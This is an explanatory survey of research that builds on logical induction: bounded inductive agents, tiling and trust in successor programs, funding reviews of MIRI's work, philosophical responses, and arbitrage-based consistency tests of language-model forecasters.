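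A reasoner is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if she meets two conditions. First, in the long run, her estimates must not on average exceed the rewards she receives. Second, she must test every hypothesis in some chosen class that infinitely often promises more than she estimates, by doing what it recommends. The class might be all the hypotheses that a program can compute within a given time. She may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if its record, the total of rewards minus promises over all the tests, falls without limit.

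When she chooses between $5 and $10, she gets the predicted $10 every time she tests the hypothesis "take $10 and expect $10". Its record therefore never falls, and she can reject it only finitely many times. This means that from some round onwards her estimate is at least $10. Since her estimates can't exceed her average rewards, she has to take $10 nearly always.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same reasoning to π. In each round she can take a known amount, x cents, or a ticket that pays $1 if a very remote binary digit of π is a 1. If she follows the hypothesis "take x and expect x", she always gets what she expected. If she follows "take the ticket and expect 49 cents", she gets at least that much on average, provided that nobody with her computing power can predict the digits. Her estimates must eventually be at least as high as both amounts, and the same is true for 49.9 cents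 and so on. To earn that much, she must take the ticket when x is below 50 and the money when x is above 50, with exceptions that become negligible.

Their general theorems extend both examples. If an efficient program can identify an option that is sure to pay at least a certain amount each round, a BRIA's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for options whose rewards are unpredictable but have a known average. Two BRIAs playing a game against each other can settle on almost any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee alone. That includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and mutual defection can also satisfy the criterion.

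The criterion never requires her to choose at random. Learning theorists often want an agent to have low regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best option's. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this with an example in which both options become more valuable the more likely she is to choose option 1. Always choosing option 1 earns 0.75, and always choosing option 2 earns 0.25. But option 2 is always worth slightly more at the moment of choice, so minimising regret leads her to always choose option 2 and earn 0.25.

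### Running a BRIA

A program can meet the criterion by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder decides what the program does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypothesis i also receives a small allowance in round n, for instance 1/(n × i²). A hypothesis that keeps earning less than it promises runs out of money and can win again only when its allowance has built up.

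This takes far less computation than LIA, because the program doesn't have to search for a fixed point. It needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Some extra time is unavoidable, for much the same reason that a logical inductor must be able to outcompute its traders. If a hypothesis could calculate the program's choice, it could always predict the maximum reward for a different option, and the program would never test that prediction.

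The auction also guarantees that, after any number of rounds, the program's total overestimate is no more than the allowances paid out so far. These come to less than 24 after a million rounds, or about 0.00002 per round. Learning to choose well can take much longer. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends $5 and promises $5, and the only other hypothesis that matters recommends $10. To win an auction, the better hypothesis has to save up more than $5 from its allowance. This takes about 150,000 rounds if it is fifth on the list, and about 3 × 10²¹ if it is tenth. A different allowance would change these figures, but as with LIA's traders, it may take a very long time for a good rule far down the list to have any effect.

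Exploration is still dangerous, too. If some hypothesis keeps promising the maximum reward for a disastrous action, a BRIA whose own estimates stay lower has to test that hypothesis infinitely often. The tests become rare. In the auction above, the first hypothesis on the list could pay for at most 28 of them in a million rounds if a rival always bid 0.5. But the theory assumes that the reasoner survives every test.

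The theory also doesn't solve the problem of commitment. Suppose a BRIA faced the bet on the parity of a digit of π every round, with a new digit each time, and had settled into taking $5 whenever the digit was even. She would average $57.50. One hypothesis always recommends taking $10, and promises $10 when the digit is even and $109 when it is odd. Whenever she tests it, the reward meets its promise, so her estimates must eventually average at least $59.50. This is more than she earns, which breaks the first condition. So a BRIA can't settle into the plan she would have chosen before calculating. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is myopic, meaning that it judges each choice by its reward in that round alone.

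The larger omission is that a BRIA has no probabilities for sentences in general. It estimates the reward of the option it takes, but its estimates don't have to fit together as a logical inductor's prices eventually do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one can strengthen the criterion so that it implies coherence. They suspect that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomises its choices, but they haven't proved it.

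### Deciding what to think about

Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture might want a logical inductor to concentrate on sentences that could help prove or refute it. LIA can't be directed in this way, because it simulates traders in a fixed order and the traders bet wherever they can. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that allocates the available computing power. It could use a partly trained inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, and could sometimes train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of computing power. They describe these ideas as purely speculative.

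To see what such a program would need, suppose a bettor can take 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a distant binary digit of π is a 1. If she doesn't calculate the digit, she takes the 60 cents. If she calculates it first, she gets $1 half the time and 60 cents the other half, or 80 cents on average. The calculation is worth up to 20 cents to her. She needs only the 50% probability to work this out, and logical inductors eventually supply it for sequences of such digits.

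She also has to know how much computation the calculation will take. That is easy to know for a digit of π and impossible in general for an unproved conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. If she might stop halfway, she needs to know how much her opinion is likely to have changed by then. A logical inductor can estimate this, because it has prices for claims about its own later prices, such as "on day 1,000 my price for this sentence will be above 90 cents". But the theorems guarantee only that such estimates become good eventually, and the bettor wants to know whether to spend this afternoon on this problem.

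A BRIA could learn a little more. One of its options can be "calculate for an hour and then bet", with a deduction from the reward for the hour spent. Over many rounds, it would learn whether calculating first increases its net reward on bets of that kind. This would not help with Goldbach's conjecture, which people have to settle only once.

### Trusting a successor

A program that can rewrite itself has to decide whether a different program would do better in its place. Researchers say that an agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn. The Alignment Forum's *Tiling Agents* explains why this was originally difficult. An agent that relies on formal proof has to prove that its successors' conclusions will be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies, roughly, that a consistent theory can't prove that everything it proves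 is true, so an agent can't prove that it is safe to trust another agent that reasons from the same axioms.

Logical inductors seemed a promising way around this problem because they trust their own later prices without proving anything about them. Eisenstat found a limited result of this kind for a program that makes one choice a day and uses a logical inductor to predict a payoff that depends on the whole sequence of choices. Under certain assumptions, it eventually expects no gain from handing control to any efficient program for a fixed number of days.

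In 2018 Appel explained why the result is hard to extend. It covers only successors whose choices the program can work out in advance, so it doesn't apply to a successor that reacts to its surroundings or is about as clever as the program itself. The payoff depends directly on the choices, so nobody in this setting can reward or punish the program based on predictions of what it will do. The period of trust also has to stay fixed, because trusting a plan for k days takes about k separate beliefs that are each accurate only in the long run. If k keeps growing, there may be no day on which all of them are accurate enough.

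Appel compares this to swimming to an island that keeps moving away. The swimmer believes that anyone who kept going would get there, but she isn't quite sure that she would keep going, so she stays on land. Even if she were 99.9% sure of completing each of a thousand stages, and the doubts were independent, she would have only a 37% chance of completing them all.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* looks only one step ahead. Its agent chooses both an action and a successor, and Appel argues that an agent that maximises its expected payoff will keep choosing successors that do the same, on four assumptions:

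- The payoff it expects from "whatever I do" equals the payoff it expects from the particular action it will take.
- The environment is fair, so an action leads to the same results whichever kind of agent takes it.
- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and copy it.
- It trusts its own later expectations, even after supposing that it takes a particular action.

The third assumption matters because otherwise the agent might have a good reason to give up control. Appel's example is an environment that rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. If another program knows the steps, the agent should give that program control, unless the agent can find out the next step and perform it itself.

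Logical inductors probably meet the first assumption in the long run, but the proof needs exact equality. One reader objected to the fourth assumption, since a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms can't settle. Appel answered that the proof uses only claims about actions, which the agent can check on the same day, but later became less confident that the assumption holds for every condition. Exploration is also a problem, because the proof requires the agent to always take the best action, and an agent that explores sometimes acts at random. Without exploration, the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be nonsense, as they were for the program that kept taking $5.

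Demski's later *Understanding Trust* turns this into a test for decision theories. A theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent, and so fails. Demski notes that this is a strict requirement, and that causal decision theory, a standard theory, fails it in Newcomb's problem. A reasoner who uses a logical inductor's beliefs to bet on the trillionth digit of π also fails it, because before she calculates the digit, she would rather be replaced by a program that takes $5 when the digit is even.

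## Who used the work, and for what

Most people who have built on logical induction already had ties to MIRI. Garrabrant altered LIA to produce the program that keeps taking $5, and Eisenstat and Appel used the results on self-trust and conditional probabilities to study programs that choose their successors. Others used the idea without the theorems. Kosoy's gamblers bet on forecasts of the world instead of sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues replaced traders with hypotheses that bid for control of a decision.

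None of them treated the problem as solved. In 2018, Demski called logical induction the gold standard while presenting Eisenstat's Bayesian alternative. Paul Christiano reviewed the result for the funder Open Philanthropy before the paper came out. Open Philanthropy describes him as tending to be the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work. Six years later, he and his colleagues discussed logical induction briefly, then set out to find an estimator that could use informal arguments.

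### Publication and teaching

In an October 2016 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said the paper was going to journals. He said MIRI didn't put publication first because an institute outside the universities can work on problems that academic careers don't reward, and he saw no sense in recreating academic incentives there. He thought logical induction was a lucky case because it was both useful in itself and likely to attract academic collaborators.

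The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, reached an academic audience first. MIRI presented it in Liverpool in the summer of 2017 at the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), whose *Accepted Papers* (2017) lists it among 39 papers. TARK brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists, and its topics included "bounded rationality and resource-bounded reasoning".

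The call for papers that Wang circulated (*CFP TARK 2017*, 2017) limited submissions to 5,000 words, in which authors had to explain what was new and compare it with earlier work. Proofs could go in an optional appendix. According to the call, the word limit was due to a shortage of time, as the 17 committee members had a little over five weeks between the deadline and their decisions. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that specialists found the idea new and significant, but rather weak evidence that anyone checked the proof that LIA works. Flint's running code for the construction and Kosoy's proof of a similar theorem with different weights are more reassuring about the proof.

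The work has also been used in teaching. Critch introduced it to a graduate seminar in 2016. A Cambridge talk on Garrabrant and colleagues' paper was advertised as covering the construction and its implications for giving AI systems the right values. AI Safety Fundamentals released a recording of MIRI's announcement, *Logical Induction (Blog Post)*, for people taking AI safety courses.

### A funder changes its mind, partly

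When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, it asked for five of MIRI's best recent results, and four of them concerned logical uncertainty. Daniel Dewey, a program officer there, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, and eight academics and four technical advisers reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy reported that, with one notable exception, reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the combined work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

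Logical induction, the fifth result, was reviewed differently. Nobody had written it up, and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic saw it. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would stay quite uncertain about that until there was a paper to examine. The harsh comparison with a graduate student is therefore little evidence about logical induction.

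Two papers led up to "Logical Induction", one on respecting logical relationships and one on learning frequencies. In the forum exchange, Nate Soares agreed that they were technically unimpressive. The proof in one of them had taken less than a week. Beforehand, he had given an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call that result good, and a 20% chance for the other. He thought the hard part was noticing that a reasoner needs both abilities, and that the obvious method for each rules out the other. Reviewers who saw the papers separately were judging how hard the proofs were to write.

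His critic, whom the others call Gregory, was unconvinced. If technical quality was the main doubt about MIRI, he asked, why send the papers least likely to settle it? Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so he thought it could hardly have had a fairer hearing. In his view, blaming their doubts on a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also discounted the early praise on blogs, because he thought it came from people MIRI already knew. He said that good papers, respect from others in the field and contact with industry would change his mind, and he thought logical induction would bring all three if it took off. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable.

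Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years and gave two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher. The announcement doesn't name the reviewer, but describes someone interested in AI safety whom the machine learning community regards as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

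This is the strongest outside endorsement that logical induction has received, but it is narrower than the sum of money suggests. It came from one reviewer, and the announcement doesn't describe what the reviewer thought the result had achieved. After weighing its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, though more confident than before that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

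The funder, unlike the philosophers, wanted to know whether this research would make advanced AI less dangerous. In 2016 its advisers had strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Someone could accept that judgement and still think that logical induction had solved the problem of logical uncertainty. Conversely, a partial solution might be enough for a designer of AI systems.

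### Old evidence, and what philosophers did next

Philosophers of science could already use a solution to explain how the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit could support Einstein's theory. The reply that physicists learned a new logical fact, that the theory accounts for the drift, faces a technical difficulty. In ordinary logic, "T implies E" is true whenever E is true, so someone already certain of the drift is also certain of the implication and has nothing left to learn. Garber therefore had to add special sentences to his language.

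A logical inductor doesn't need them, because its language can already express the claim that a particular calculation from Einstein's equations gives the observed figure. Until someone does the calculation, the price of that claim can be well below $1, and when the result arrives, the price of the theory can move too. It is less clear whether the theory's price would move in the right direction, and the 2016 paper doesn't show that a newly invented theory will get credit for old facts.

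Over a long series of theories, the criterion does lead an inductor to give higher prices to predictions from theories that fit known facts, if such theories have done well before. Suppose that every day someone proposes a new formula for the outputs of a slow program, and we keep the formulas that reproduce a table of known outputs. Suppose 90% of these correctly predict a new output, and no efficient rule can pick out the other 10%. The theorem about pseudorandom sequences then implies that the inductor's price for "the nth formula gets its new output right" approaches 90 cents. If formulas that fail on the table succeed only 10% of the time, and just as unpredictably, the prices for their predictions approach 10 cents.

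General relativity is a single case, however, and the criterion doesn't constrain single cases. LIA's construction doesn't help either. If the fiftieth trader on its list bets according to a new theory, that trader starts on day 50 with a small fixed weight, no matter how much it would have won on earlier days.

Philosophers kept proposing their own ways to avoid assuming logical omniscience. Dogramaci (2018) starts from Hacking's old suggestion that a person has to respect a logical fact only when she knows that it is a logical fact, and turns this into rules for how beliefs should change during reasoning. These rules are very different from logical induction. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 30% and B 20%, and then learns that A implies B. On Dogramaci's view, she is at fault until she corrects one of the numbers, while the logical induction criterion lets her wait for any finite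 number of days. But if she gives a 95% probability to each of an endless series of remote digits of π being a 7, she fails the criterion, even though she isn't ignoring any logical fact she knows.

Elga and Rayo (2021) also looked for rules that apply to a person's actual state of belief. I suspect this difference in aim partly explains the distance between the two literatures. Philosophers mostly want to know what someone should believe now, given what she has worked out so far, and they can't learn that from a criterion that any finite stretch of beliefs can satisfy.

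Much of the formal work on probability still assumes logical omniscience. In *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, which doesn't attempt a complete survey, Hosni and Landes (2023) argue that logicians have useful and neglected tools for reasoning under uncertainty. Their basic definition gives probability 1 to every logical truth built from a finite set of basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". They call an agent uncertain when she doesn't know whether an event is true or false, and they borrow Émile Borel's example of a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. A claim about a digit of π could be a basic sentence in this framework, and an agent could give it 10%. But the framework wouldn't connect the claim to the definition of π, and that connection is what distinguishes the digit from the coin. LIA's plausible worlds also lack this connection at first,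 until the deductive process supplies it.

### Testing language models by arbitrage

Betting against a reasoner's probabilities has also become a way to test language models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to evaluate forecasts about events years away, before anyone could know which were right. They asked a model several logically related questions and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against its answers.

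The model's probabilities serve as the opening prices of an automated dealer. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, so a trader who moves a price in the wrong direction loses money. Suppose the model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The trader moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first claim and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. Either way the profit is about 1 cent, and no other choice of prices guarantees more. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if it allows this much profit.

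Errors near 0 and 100% cost more. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a guaranteed profit of 5.7 cents. This seems right, since a forecaster who says 1% when she should say 11% has made a much bigger mistake than one who says 50% when she should say 60%.

The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and all had resolved by August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets, and a further check removed sets with faulty logic. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from that year on 500 sets for each of ten rules, except for one expensive model, which they tested on 50. They also measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error, to see whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed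 each rule, and how strongly the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from the forecasting sites and the second for questions from the news.

| Rule | What it requires | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P total 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
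| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| AndOr | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Cond | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
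| CondCond | The same for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P equals the average of P given Q and P given not-Q, weighted by how likely each is | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

A model that Paleka and colleagues considered one of the best reasoners of its time gave an event and its negation clearly incompatible probabilities more than half the time. The correlations between inconsistency and inaccuracy are less clear. Over all ten rules, they were 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets of questions. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with inaccuracy almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so part of the effect is just that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Inconsistency on the two rules about conditional probability correlated with inaccuracy much more strongly than the exam did on both sets. That makes luck a less likely explanation,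 though it is still possible with so few forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by trading against it. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its negation, then reports the trader's corrected price. If the model gave 50% for the event and 60% for its negation, the program would report 45% for the event. It can apply the correction again to its own output, up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program corrected, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

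Logical induction gives a reason to expect this. LIA run with a handful of traders is protected only against exploitation by those traders, and each of these rules amounts to one trader who looks for one kind of mismatch. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules without knowing anything about the questions. Logical inductors become accurate because of other traders, who notice when claims of some kind turn out true more often than their prices suggest, and who profit once the answers are known. These traders can't learn from a set of questions that have no answers yet.

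Paleka and colleagues' method gives a number for how bad a set of beliefs is on a given day, which the logical induction criterion does not. They also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and anyone can use them to score a forecaster now.

This is not an application of logical induction. The reference list includes Robin Hanson's work on automated market makers and an encyclopedia article on Dutch books, but not the 2016 paper. One of the lead authors, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, knew the paper, since he and Tran-Thanh criticised it the same year the tests appeared, when they proposed betting on sentences through a game. The tests and logical induction both derive from Ramsey's and de Finetti's betting arguments, and the tests would probably be much the same if MIRI had never published the paper.

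### MIRI's own course

In May 2016, before the paper appeared, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside its theoretical one. By October, half of the research team had started work on it, according to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum. The new agenda's main author was Jessica Taylor, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction* with four others.

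Work on the theory also continued. In late 2016 MIRI reported a new result on the range of final beliefs that logical inductors can have. The following August it reported the TARK presentation and new forum posts, including one on the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle about whether to choose an action for what it causes or for what it is evidence of. Garrabrant described obstacles for decision theory the same year, and Demski and Appel later studied trolls and trustworthy successors.

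Most of this later work appeared as forum posts, many of them labelled as sketches or preliminary attempts. That suited a small group whose members could ask each other about missing steps, but it makes the work harder for anyone else to check. For example, there is still no published proof of Eisenstat's theorem about the weaker criterion.
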